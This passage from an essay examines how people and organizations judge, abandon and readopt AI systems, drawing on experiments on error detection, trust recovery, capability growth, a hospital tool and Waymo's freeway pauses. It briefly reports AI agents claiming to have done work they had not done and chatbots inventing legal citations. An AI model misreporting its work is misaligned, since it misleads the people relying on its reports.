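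In Beck's experiment, three bad suggestions at the start made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven. This is weaker evidence against the idea that early failures ruin trust than it seems, because participants had to find the early errors themselves, and some may have thought the bad suggestions were fine. In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, the researchers showed participants the true result each time. Beck's participants also had to look at every suggestion, so the experiment couldn't show whether anyone would have stopped using the system.

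People caught some kinds of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of garbled figures, such as those with swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the definitions. A bonus for the most accurate participants did not help. People also marked fewer suggestions as wrong when they had to supply the right figure.

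Participants sometimes made the opposite mistake and rejected a correct suggestion. Seeing why one suggestion was technically correct took specialist knowledge of how companies account for electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

If a user judges a system by how its output looks to her, her estimate of its success rate will settle at

$$s(1-f)+(1-s)(1-d)$$

where *s* is the true success rate, *d* is the share of errors she catches, and *f* is the share of good results that she wrongly rejects. Suppose an office has two tools and nobody rejects good work. The catch rates in the table come from Beck and colleagues, and the success rates are invented.

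| Tool's usual error | True success rate | Share of errors caught | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled figures | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Misapplied definitions | 70% | 31% | 91% |

The worse tool looks better, and no amount of further use will correct that impression. Rejecting good work makes a tool look worse than it is. If a system is right 80% of the time, and a user catches 31% of its errors but also rejects a quarter of its good results, her estimate of its accuracy would settle at 74%, so returning to the system wouldn't fully correct her low opinion either.

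Undetected errors also reduce the number of people who leave. If users caught only 31% of failures, 1.1% of them would leave the earlier 80% system after three tasks, instead of 10.4%.

People are probably worse at detecting errors outside the laboratory than in Beck's experiment, where checking was the whole task. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on chatbots that give people false but plausible information. It separates doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A user may doubt an answer and not check it, or check it and miss the error. If she doubts half of the wrong answers, checks 60% of those and finds the error in 80% of her checks, she catches 24% of the wrong answers. False answers can be as fluent and confident as true ones, so their wording often gives her no reason to doubt them.

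Satisfaction is a poor guide too. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people choosing a car enjoyed searching with a language model more than with a conventional search engine, even when the model led them to less accurate decisions. They also caution that few studies measure doubt or checking directly. Most record only whether people relied on the answer, so researchers often can't tell whether someone who accepted a false answer trusted it or suspected it but couldn't find the mistake.

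Some undetected errors come to light later, with serious consequences. Courts in several countries have punished lawyers for filing documents with citations that AI had invented. A lawyer in that position may have formed a high opinion of the tool by using it, and kept that opinion until a judge looked up the cases.

### Both errors at once

The objection that some errors go undetected limits the missing-feedback view but does not refute it. People who noticed a failure and stopped using the system still see no new results that could correct their low opinion of it.

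Beck and colleagues found that people doing the same task both accepted wrong AI suggestions and rejected correct ones. A week before the experiment, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. The more sceptical half of this group caught more wrong suggestions than the more enthusiastic half, but also rejected more correct ones.

The sceptics were more accurate overall, but partly because four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sceptic misjudges 30% of both right and wrong suggestions, while an enthusiast misjudges 20% of right ones and 40% of wrong ones. If four suggestions in seven are wrong, the sceptic misjudges 30% overall and the enthusiast 31%. If only one in twenty is wrong, the sceptic still misjudges 30%, but the enthusiast misjudges 21%. Scepticism that helped people with an unreliable system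 can become underreliance when the system improves.

A particular failure may also affect some people more than others. In the diagram experiment, mistakes on easy tasks did not lower bids significantly more than mistakes on hard ones. Follow-up analyses by Anthis and colleagues suggest that easy-task mistakes may have had a larger effect than hard-task mistakes among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, so future studies would need to test the result.

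The same people can also make both errors, relying on AI too little and too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered quiz questions and could consult two AI systems. The teams failed to take correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped them, and gave up a correct answer because of wrong advice in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with one. Both rates are low, and they don't show which error was more common overall, because they are shares of different sets of questions. When a team started with a wrong answer and one of the AIs agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time, relying too much on one system and too little on the other in the same decision. Teams that were good at answering questions were not reliably better at using the AIs.

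An average rate of use can hide both overuse and underuse. Suppose a tool is worth using for half of an office's tasks. Half the staff use it for everything, and the other half stopped using it after seeing it fail. The office uses the tool for half of its tasks, which looks ideal, but half of its decisions about whether to use the tool are wrong. If the manager urges everyone to use it more, those who had stopped may discover what it does well, but they may also start accepting mistakes they can't see.

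## Do users notice when a system they left has improved?

Suppose the maker of that office's tool fixes most of its faults. Staff who still use it may notice within days. Those who stopped using it see no change in their own work, and some may go on describing the old version for years.

People notice an improvement only if they see the new results and let those results change their opinion. Most experiments test only whether opinions change, because participants see every result. They often come to rely more on a system that performs well, though some stay wary until the experiment ends.

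### People who keep seeing results

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people bet on a simulated question-answering system. For each of 60 questions, participants saw the system's answer and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on that judgement. They then learned whether the answer was correct. The system was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a good guide to whether an answer was right. For one group, it answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly and with high confidence, then went back to normal for the remaining 45.

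People who saw the five confident errors bet about 5 cents per question on average, compared with 7 cents among those who did not. When the researchers varied the number of errors, participants who had seen none were betting 6.8 cents after question 40, and those who had seen five were betting 5.3. A single error lowered bets by an amount that chance could explain. After question 40, the people who had seen five errors could again tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the others (90% against 92%), but they still bet less and so earned less.

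Some of this caution was reasonable. A participant who tallied the answers given with more than 70% confidence would have counted about 14 right and five wrong by the end. All the wrong ones came from the bad stretch, but she couldn't know that it would not return. Participants were also betting on their own judgement, so a low bet may partly reflect doubt about themselves. The experiment took less than seven minutes on average, so it provides little evidence of how people feel a month later.

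In a flood-forecasting task, participants came to rely more on an algorithm as it gave good forecasts after one very bad one. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, asked people to predict a river's water level ten times. Each time, participants made a forecast, saw an adviser's forecast and could then adjust their own towards it. Some were told the adviser was an algorithm and others that it was a human expert, but both groups saw the same advice. Following the first piece of advice cost participants 30% of their starting budget, while the other nine pieces were good. Everyone learned the true water level after each round.

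Among the 87 people in the analysis, the bad forecast did not detectably reduce reliance on the algorithm more than reliance on the human adviser. Between the second and tenth rounds, the weight people gave the algorithm's advice rose by 0.28 more than the weight they gave the human's, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. The paper's title refers to recovery from algorithm aversion, but these participants had not clearly developed any. The sample was small, and the margin of error for the first comparison was about 0.27, three-quarters of the average weight people gave to advice, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable drop. Participants also saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which may have reassured them that the bad forecast was unusual.

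In the two experiments in *When Algorithms Err* (2023), a large error soon after people started using an algorithm caused a substantial, lasting drop in their reliance on it, while an error after long use had a smaller, temporary effect.

People who weigh every result equally would also react more strongly to an early error at first. One failure in the first three tasks gives a success rate of 67%, while one failure after 50 successes gives 98%. But equal weighting can't explain why the effect lasts when people keep seeing results. After 100 tasks with a single failure, the average is 99% no matter when the failure happened. A lasting effect suggests that early results influence how people interpret later ones, or how closely they look at them.

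The timing of the error no longer made a significant difference when users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions. This may explain why the error in the first flood forecast did no clear lasting damage, since participants could move as far towards the advice as they liked. People have less reason to abandon a system when they can follow its advice in part than when they must accept or reject it entirely.

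In *The adoption of algorithmic decision-making agents over time* (Freisinger, Unfried and Schneider, 2022), 474 participants played seven rounds. In each, they either predicted which of three crowdfunding projects would succeed or let an algorithm decide. Afterwards they learned how much they had won and how the algorithm would have done, even if they hadn't used it.

In the control group, use of the algorithm rose from 50% of choices in the first two rounds to 67% in the last two. Use dipped in the fourth round, after participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, and then recovered. In a statistical model of all the groups, an error in the previous round cut the odds of using the algorithm by about 36%, but each further round raised them by about 31%, so two further rounds more than offset an error. Freisinger and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion seems to be temporary. However,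 their participants received a report after every round on what they had missed, and few people get such reports about an office tool they have stopped using.

### Results that don't change minds

Some people don't respond much even to a complete record. Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, where 88 players played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a human opponent. In each round, players made a choice, saw an algorithm's recommendation, and then kept or changed their choice. They then saw the result and what would have happened if they had done the opposite.

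Players rejected advice in 50% of the rounds that followed a rejection, compared with 27% of the rounds that followed an acceptance. This is partly because some players rejected more advice than others. But the same player was also more likely to reject advice after rejecting it and winning or drawing than after accepting it and drawing. The gap between the players who rejected the most advice and the rest also widened as the game went on.

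After a win, players ignored what the other choice would have brought them. When they rejected advice and lost, they responded if they saw that the advice would have won. An employee who has just written a good summary by hand is like the winning player. Nothing has gone wrong, so she has little reason to ask whether the tool would have done it just as well in a minute.

The algorithm's advantage was also hard to see. Players who consistently followed its advice raised their chance of winning a round from about 31% to 35% and cut their chance of losing from 35% to 31%. With two points for a win and one for a draw, this is worth about 4.5 points over 50 rounds. Luck alone typically moves a 50-round score by nearly six points. Users could miss a modest improvement in an AI tool for the same reason, even if they saw every result.

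Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, found a different kind of inertia when they reanalysed their experiment on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. Their first analysis had shown that people's estimates of the assistant's accuracy moved, on average, only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. In the reanalysis, they found that participants didn't change their estimate at all after 67% of results, but moved it by about the full amount when they did change it.

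The researchers warn against concluding that people are nearly perfect learners once they start paying attention, because the second figure excludes every case in which an estimate did not change. Some participants may also have changed their minds too slightly to bother moving the slider, say from 70 to 71. But the people who never moved it ended up as inaccurate as they began, with an average error of about 30 percentage points, while the others reduced theirs from about 30 points to 21.

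These participants saw every result, so missing feedback cannot explain why some of them never revised their estimates. This suggests that not all outdated opinions of AI come from people not looking. Participants were more likely to revise their estimates when a result differed more from what they expected. This is encouraging for a system that has improved a lot, because someone who expects it to fail should find its successes surprising. However, participants revised their estimates somewhat less often after a success than after an equally surprising failure. The assistant's accuracy also stayed the same throughout each task, so the experiment does not show how people react when a system changes.

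When a system improves, even a user who gives every result equal weight is slow to learn it, because results from the old version hold her estimate down. Suppose a tool that used to succeed half the time now succeeds 95% of the time. A user who did 100 tasks with the old version and averages all her results would need another 800 tasks before her estimate reached 90%. Someone who left after three tasks, believing that the tool succeeded a quarter of the time, would need only about 39 after coming back.

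The loyal user would notice much sooner if she gave more weight to recent results. If each new result counted for a tenth of her estimate, she would reach 90% after about 21 tasks. But weighting recent results more heavily also makes the hot stove effect last. If she knew the date of the update, she could avoid this trade-off by ignoring earlier results.

### People who stop looking

The early version of this tool succeeds half the time. Under the earlier rule that users leave after two or three failures in their first three tasks, half of them leave. On average, those who leave believe that it succeeds 25% of the time, so they underrate even the old version.

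The tool's success rate then rises to 95%. If nobody who left tries it again, they all still have the same opinion of it a year later. Suppose instead that each of them has a fixed chance of trying it again each month, and judges it afresh on three tasks. For the table, we assume that everyone using the tool at the end of the year has learned its new success rate.

| Chance of trying again each month | Leavers still away after a year | Average estimate among everyone who ever used it |
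|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 2% | 79% | 67% |
| 10% | 29% | 85% |
| 30% | 1% | 94% |

Almost everyone who tries the new version stays, because fewer than one in a hundred sees two or more failures in three tasks. How long people keep their old opinion therefore depends almost entirely on how often they try the system again. If each person who left has a 10% chance of trying it again each month, half are back after about seven months.

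The table probably overstates how quickly leavers return at any given average rate, because it assumes that all of them are equally likely to do so. A quarter of them saw the tool fail all three times and have the least reason to try again. Suppose half of the leavers have a 20% chance of trying again each month and the other half never do. The average chance starts at 10%, as in the third row, but falls as people in the first half return. After a year, 54% of leavers are still away instead of 29%, and most of them will never try again.

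People who do try again may not get the improved version. In April 2026, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many people would expect. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, it gave April 2024. Willison (2026) thought people naturally assume that the model they can speak to is the company's best.

In the example, suppose each leaver has a 10% chance of trying again each month, but half of these attempts reach the old version. After a year, about 39% of the leavers are still away. Another 20% have gone back to the old version and stayed, so they don't know about the improvement either. People who have just retried the old version may be more confident in their outdated opinion because they think they have checked it.

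### How quickly a verdict goes out of date

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", or how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026.

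An earlier 2026 post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, found the same tenfold pace in METR's data and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. A programmer who gave up on AI in March 2025 because it could not handle a half-day job may have been right at the time, but that opinion is now badly out of date.

Scores can change even faster on a single test. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules and goals the player has to work out. People could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on that setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Someone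 who read the March result and then stopped following the scores for six months would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

The software around a model also affects how well it performs. The same GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize ran it with software that let it reuse its earlier reasoning. Two people who try the same model through different products may therefore form very different opinions of it, and both may be right about the product they used.

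These figures don't show that every kind of failure is disappearing at the same speed, because completing longer software tasks or solving unfamiliar puzzles is different from copying a growth rate correctly out of a market report. Andrej Karpathy made a similar distinction in the April 2026 X post from which Axios took his remark about people who judge AI by the free ChatGPT. He thought recent progress had been most dramatic in technical fields such as programming, and less noticeable in ordinary searching, writing and advice. In the part Willison quotes, he explains that in programming, developers can train a model against answers a computer can check, such as whether a test passes.

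If Karpathy is right, a programmer who stopped using the system a year ago has missed more improvement than the employee who wanted summaries. The employee has probably missed some too, since Illingworth found that invented references had become rare in his own use between April and November.

People have complained since at least 2023 that others judge AI by its weaker versions. Willison (2023) quoted Ethan Mollick, who used to ask audiences which version of ChatGPT they had tried. Nearly everyone had used the free version, and almost nobody had used GPT-4, then the most advanced. Like Karpathy's post, this is one person's impression, and it describes people who had never tried the better version rather than people who tried AI and left.

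### Who stays away

Few Americans who don't use chatbots expect to start soon. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, in which 51% said they never use chatbots. Of these non-users, 67% thought they were unlikely to start within a year, including 40% who said they were "not at all" likely to. Sixteen percent thought it somewhat likely, and 5% very or extremely likely.

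If every non-user who considered themselves at least somewhat likely to try a chatbot within a year did so, 21% would try one, or about 2% a month. In the table, that rate leaves 79% of leavers still away after a year. The comparison is loose, because people often mispredict what they will do and chatbot use in the United States is rising. But it suggests that 10% a month may be too high for people with no particular reason to look again.

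The survey gives less support to the idea that failures drove these people away. Of the non-users, 45% (about 23% of all adults) cited distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason. More cited lack of interest (60%) or worry about their personal information (54%), and 29% said they didn't know how to use chatbots. Better accuracy would not remove these other reasons. Axios likewise distinguishes its doubters from "resisters", who understand AI and want nothing to do with it.

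Pew did not separate people who had tried a chatbot and stopped using it from those who had never tried one. Someone can distrust chatbots because one made up a figure in her slides or because of a story on the news. To estimate how many people hold outdated opinions from their own experience, researchers would have to ask them when they last used a chatbot, which one, and what went wrong.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite gap, since it includes only people who still use AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. The researchers showed 73 experienced users descriptions of failures, such as an agent claiming to have done something it hadn't. Participants said whether each failure had ever happened to them, how serious it was and how willing they would be to delegate again.

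Participants rated failures they had experienced about 0.6 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than failures they had not experienced but considered plausible. They were also about 0.9 points more willing to delegate after the failures they had experienced. One participant described throwing away all of an agent's changes and redoing the fix themselves, yet called the failure only slightly serious and expected to delegate again.

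Living through a failure may make people less afraid of it, partly because they learn how to deal with it. But the sample could not include anyone who had stopped using agents, so the study would have missed people driven away by a failure. Those it did include reported using agents almost as often as the scale allowed. The study therefore shows that many people keep using agents after failures, but it can't show how long the others stay away.

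Field evidence about people who keep receiving advice is also mixed. Gill and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Liu and colleagues in which store managers kept their initial attitudes towards an algorithm even after it produced good results. They also cite Lin, Kim and Tong, who found that diabetes patients relied more on an algorithm's advice after making mistakes of their own. The second finding suggests that a wrong figure in a summary the employee wrote by hand might do more to make her reconsider the tool than its recent successes, which she doesn't see.

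### What reaches people who have left

The example so far assumes that people who leave a system hear nothing more about it, which is rarely true. They read the news, talk to colleagues and come across AI in products they already use. Google, for instance, places AI-written answers above many of its search results, so a person who has stopped using chatbots may still read AI-written text several times a day.

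Information from other users can increase people's use of an algorithm. In the crowdfunding experiment, Freisinger and colleagues told one group that 113 earlier participants had mostly used the algorithm and won €3.11 on average, while 47 had mostly avoided it and won €2.40. This group used the algorithm for about 73% of its choices in the first two rounds, compared with 50% in the group not told this. Over all seven rounds, its members used the algorithm 5.3 times on average, compared with 4.1 in the other group.

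Such news only has to persuade people to try the system again, even if they still doubt that it is good. In the table, raising the monthly chance of another try from 2% to 10% reduces the share of leavers still away after a year from 79% to 29%. The best argument against expecting outdated opinions to last is that even a sceptical person may spend ten minutes on something her colleagues keep praising.

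However, the participants in the crowdfunding experiment had not left the algorithm after a bad experience. They also received an exact comparison of winnings, which colleagues can rarely offer. An employee who hears that the tool is "much better now" doesn't learn whether it still invents figures. The message included both how many people had used the algorithm and how much they had won, so the experiment cannot show which persuaded participants.

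People who have stopped using a system still hear about its failures, but only through descriptions. Mittal and colleagues compare their results to a known pattern in research on risky choices, in which people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience. If this applies here, a viral story about a chatbot's mistake should worry former users more than people who used the chatbot that morning and saw it work.

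Second-hand reports may also describe problems that have become less common. Mittal and colleagues analysed Reddit posts about AI agents. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of reported failures in which an agent ignored instructions or departed from the expected plan fell from 31% to 21%. The share in which agents wasted resources, kept running without progress or stopped too soon grew. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. But they suggest that someone who left in early 2025 because an agent ignored her instructions would find a somewhat different mix of problems today.

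People who stop using a chatbot may still see firsthand how well AI works through features in other products, but those features often run on a different system. A person who sees a poor AI answer above her search results may think less of the chatbot she left, even though a different company made it. A good answer could raise her opinion of the chatbot in the same way, if she notices that AI wrote the answer.

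In none of the experiments discussed here did people stop using an AI system that then improved without their seeing it. In the betting and flood-forecasting experiments, everyone saw the good results that followed the bad ones. The rock-paper-scissors players and crowdfunding investors learned what the algorithm would have done even when they ignored it. The closest match is the game described earlier, in which a neglected option can become the better one and players find out only by choosing it. That game tests how people explore, but its options are not AI systems that have made embarrassing mistakes.

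A suitable experiment would let people give up on a weak AI system, replace it with a better one halfway through, and show the new results to only some of those who had left. Everyone who left could return at a small cost. If the people who saw the results came back much sooner than the others, the others would be staying away because they lacked feedback. If both groups stayed away equally long, inertia or harsh judgement would be a better explanation. The researchers would also need a group whose system never improved, to see how many people would have come back anyway.

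## How organizations suspend, drop and readmit AI systems

Employees who give up on an AI tool no longer see its results, but their employer may still see many of them. The company can log every output, run a pilot in one department, ask the vendor for test scores or find out how well the tool works at other firms. It can also suspend the tool for some tasks and keep it for the rest. But one manager can switch the tool off for everybody, and the company can then lose all its evidence at once.

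### Pooled records and single decisions

Suppose a firm gives the earlier system, which succeeds on 80% of tasks, to 40 employees who each try it on three tasks. If everyone decides alone, about four of them will see two or more failures and stop using the system. The other 36 will keep using it and can tell those four what they are missing. If the firm pools all 120 results before deciding, its estimate of the success rate will usually fall between 73% and 87%, so it is very unlikely to reject the system because of bad luck.

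If one manager tries the system on three tasks and decides for the whole office, there is a 10.4% chance that the manager sees at least two failures and cancels it for all 40 people. On average, about four people per office lose the tool, the same as when everyone decides alone. But once a manager cancels it, that office has no users left to report that it works.

Organizations therefore judge a system better than individuals only if somebody collects the results and looks at them before deciding.

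### A hospital tool with benefits that staff couldn't see

Sperber, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*, studied a system that Duke University Hospital introduced in November 2017 to predict which patients are likely to be readmitted soon after going home. The US agency that runs Medicare cuts payments to hospitals with too many such readmissions. The tool puts a score from 0 to 100 in each patient's record, with a red label for high risk, so that staff can arrange extra follow-up.

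Staff used the tool less over the years. The researchers held three workshops in which case managers, therapists and resident physicians diagrammed the likely reasons. Trained staff had left, COVID-19 had taken up everyone's attention, and the hospital had begun to focus on shortening stays. Some staff did not know the score existed. Some case managers had learned from the red labels which patients needed a closer look, and then relied on the labels less. One said, "now we know what we're looking for". The researchers did not mention any embarrassing mistake by the tool.

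Staff also found it hard to tell whether the tool helped. Readmissions are fairly rare, and the team that sends a patient home often doesn't treat them if they come back. When a patient stays well, staff can't see whether the score made a difference. "It may not be obvious that it actually works," says Scott Rockart, one of the researchers, in *When Tech Tools Get Adopted or Ignored at Work*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business.

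A rough calculation suggests that a hospital could detect a fall in readmissions much sooner than any of its doctors. *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record*, an earlier report on the same tool, cites an estimate that about 27% of readmissions are preventable. Suppose 15% of patients come back, and using the tool prevents half of the preventable cases. A doctor who discharges 20 patients a month would then see an average of 2.6 return instead of 3. That number typically varies by about 1.6 a month by chance, so she would need roughly five years to notice the improvement. The hospital discharges more than 100 patients a day, so its readmissions would fall by about 60 a month, three times the typical chance variation. Its managers could notice the change within a month, although they might not know what caused it. At Duke, for instance, managers were also bringing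 staff from different professions together to discuss patients.

Sperber and colleagues turned the staff's diagrams into a simulation. In the simulation, pressure from the payment cuts led the hospital to adopt the tool, but its interest faded as readmissions approached the official target. When the researchers made competing priorities stronger, interest faded sooner and fewer staff received training. They then kept those stronger priorities but lowered the evidence staff needed to believe in the tool from 100 avoided readmissions a month to 3.5. Staff then stayed interested after management had turned to other priorities, and readmissions fell below the target.

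The simulation shows that the staff's explanation is coherent, but not that it is correct. The evidence for the decline comes from staff accounts rather than usage logs. Still, the case is a useful warning against judging a system's quality by how little people use it. A new manager at such a hospital might see that hardly anyone looks at the score and conclude that it has failed.

### What an organization forgets

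A company that drops an AI system may also become worse at judging the next one. The people who knew the old system's typical faults change jobs, and nobody updates the test cases.

Meyer and Zwiebel (2007), in *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior*, modelled this kind of loss in hiring and other repeated decisions. An organization accepts or rejects each of a series of new opportunities on imperfect evidence. Every acceptance makes its later evidence more precise, but a single rejection returns that precision to its starting level. In their main example, a firm sees only the combined output of a junior and a senior employee. If it promoted the senior from within, it already knows something about that person's contribution and can use this to estimate the junior's share. If it hired the senior from outside, it has to start learning again.

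Similarly, a company that has adopted the last few versions of an AI system has staff who can tell whether a new version is any good. In the model, the quality of one opportunity (here, a version) is unrelated to the quality of the next. A company that rejects a new version therefore does so because it has become worse at telling good versions from bad ones, not because it holds the old version's failures against the new one, as in the hot stove effect.

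The chance that the organization accepts the next opportunity is

$$p(k)=1-\Phi\left(\frac{c_k}{\sqrt{k/(k+1)}}\right)$$

Quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accumulated expertise, *k*, is 1 just after a rejection and rises by 1 with each acceptance. The organization accepts anything with an estimated quality of at least *c*.

The table applies the formula to two companies that think only about the current decision. One does well enough without AI that a new version must be clearly better than average to be worth adopting. The other would accept a version slightly below average.

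| Quality the company requires | Chance of adopting just after a rejection | Chance of adopting after eight adoptions in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 above average | 24% | 30% |
| 0.5 below average | 76% | 70% |

Without expertise, both companies tend to follow their initial leanings. The demanding company rejects versions more often because weak evidence rarely convinces it that one is exceptional, while the easygoing company adopts them more often because weak evidence rarely deters it. Both make worse decisions as a result. For example, the demanding company's average gain per decision is 0.18 after eight adoptions but only 0.10 just after a rejection.

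A company that thinks ahead has another reason to keep accepting versions, since rejecting one would waste what it has learned. Meyer and Zwiebel prove that this makes acceptance more likely with experience whenever the alternative is at least as good as an average new opportunity. If the alternative is bad enough, experience can make the organization pickier.

The model assumes that a company loses all its expertise after one rejection, which is a strong assumption for AI systems. A company that suspends a tool in one department still has experienced users in the others and can keep its old test results. Expertise also loses some of its value when a new version fails in new ways. But the model explains how a company can be slow to readopt AI even if everyone who disliked the old system has left.

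### Managers with something to lose

Good records won't help much if decision-makers worry about how their decisions make them look. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a worker who makes forecasts with an algorithm's help. The employer judges the worker's skill from the algorithm's forecast, the worker's forecast and the outcome. Skilled workers are more accurate than the algorithm and unskilled workers are less accurate, so only skilled workers should overrule it. But if only they did, overruling the algorithm would prove that a worker was skilled, and unskilled workers would want to do it too. Weitzner shows that unskilled workers must therefore sometimes overrule the algorithm when they shouldn't.

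Suppose skilled workers are right 90% of the time, the algorithm 80% and unskilled workers 60%, and half the workers are skilled. With these invented figures, an unskilled worker in Weitzner's model overrules the algorithm in 55% of their disagreements, although she is right in only 27% of them. This lowers her accuracy to 69%, from the 80% she would get by always following the algorithm. The workforce as a whole is then right slightly less often than the algorithm alone.

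Nobody in this model lacks feedback or dislikes machines, so giving the employer more data would not solve the problem. Workers also overrule the algorithm more often when it is less accurate. This is partly because skilled workers then have good reason to overrule it more, so overruling makes a worker look more skilled.

Weitzner's model is about workers whose employer judges them, but the managers who decide whether to bring a system back have reputations too. If a manager readmits a chatbot that once embarrassed the company and it does so again, everyone will know whose decision it was. Nobody measures the time and money the company loses if the manager leaves it off two years too long. An ambitious manager may therefore wait even when the evidence favours readmitting it.

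Some executives stay cautious for years after a failure. *Looking in the Rearview Mirror* (Dittmar and Duchin, 2016) followed the careers of over 9,000 managers and found that companies run by chief executives who had lived through financial distress borrowed less, held more cash and invested less than others. To separate the executive's influence from the company's, the study used distress that executives had experienced at other firms and in earlier jobs below chief executive. According to Goyal's (2016) summary for investors, 23.8% of the chief executives had such experience, and their firms had 7–13% less debt, 5–12% more cash and 5–10% less capital spending. Good experiences had hardly any effect. *Hot-Stove Effects* (2021) found that chief executives with similar histories were also less likely to pay dividends.

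The hot stove effect would produce this difference between good and bad experiences, since executives who avoid debt don't see how well borrowing would have worked. But they might instead remember failures more vividly, or have learned something true about the danger of debt. Dittmar and Duchin found stronger effects when the distress was more recent, which points towards memory. If missing feedback were the only cause, an executive who saw no new evidence would be just as cautious after ten years as after two. The effects were also stronger in poorly governed firms, so a watchful board may limit the influence of an executive's personal caution.

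None of this research is about AI. If managers react to failed AI projects in the same way, a company could be wary of a system because of a failure at its chief executive's previous employer, and the company's own records would not explain the wariness.

### What companies hear from each other

News from other companies may have the opposite bias. Denrell (2003) argued that managers see too few failures when they learn from other organizations. Companies with unsuccessful strategies either close or change course, so information about those strategies becomes scarce (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004). Risky practices can then look profitable even if they have no effect on average performance.

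Suppose 100 firms use AI for almost everything and another 100 use it for a few tasks. On average AI adds nothing to profits in either group, but individual results have a standard deviation of $2 million among the heavy users and $1 million among the light users. Firms that lose more than $1 million abandon the project and stop talking about it. An observer would then find 69 heavy users with an average gain of about $1 million and 84 light users with an average gain of about $290,000, and could wrongly conclude that using AI for everything is more profitable.

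A manager could therefore underrate the system she dropped and overrate what AI does for her competitors. These errors don't reliably cancel out. Success stories might persuade her to try the system again, which would correct her low opinion if it has improved. They might also persuade her to buy something much more ambitious than her company needs.

In *Learning from Omission Errors*, an undated draft, 123 people played managers who decided 20 times whether to launch a car. Participants who saw results only for the cars they launched learned from bad launches, and each recent bad launch raised their odds of a correct decision by 43%. They showed no detectable learning from rejecting good cars. When the researchers revealed how rejected cars would have sold, each mistaken rejection raised the odds of a correct decision by 39%.

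A third group saw a competitor's cars and profits instead. Participants who were ahead of the competitor learned from their mistaken rejections, but those who were behind showed no clear sign of doing so. In a follow-up experiment, the longer participants were ahead, the more attention they paid to the competitor. If companies behave similarly, a company that has fallen behind since dropping an AI system may be too focused on its own mistakes to learn from rivals that kept the system.

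The evidence for this is modest. The samples were small, and the result for participants who were ahead was significant by the usual standard in a simpler version of the task but not in the main one. The analysis also compared people with their own average over the 20 rounds. For a given average, more mistakes in early rounds mean fewer in later ones, which can look like learning even if there was none.

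### Waymo's two freeway pauses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, withdrew its cars from freeways twice in 2026 but kept them running elsewhere. The case is well documented because reporters and regulators follow Waymo closely. Companies that stop using an AI tool rarely announce it, so prominent cases like this one cannot show how often organizations drop AI systems or how long they go without them.

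| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Start | May 2026 | November 2026 |
| What failed | Several cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction | Several cars entered a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic |
| Who acted | Waymo | California's regulators, then Waymo nationwide |
| What continued | Driving on other roads | Rides on city streets |
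| What came before a return | A recall and a software update | No return date announced at the time |

Waymo's cars began returning to freeways in late July, Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. They returned in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles after an update improved how they recognize construction zones and choose routes, according to Newsradio WOOD's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). Waymo had also recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). By November, Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, Aguilar Prieto (2026) noted in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

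The fix evidently did not solve the whole problem. California called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from its freeways, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

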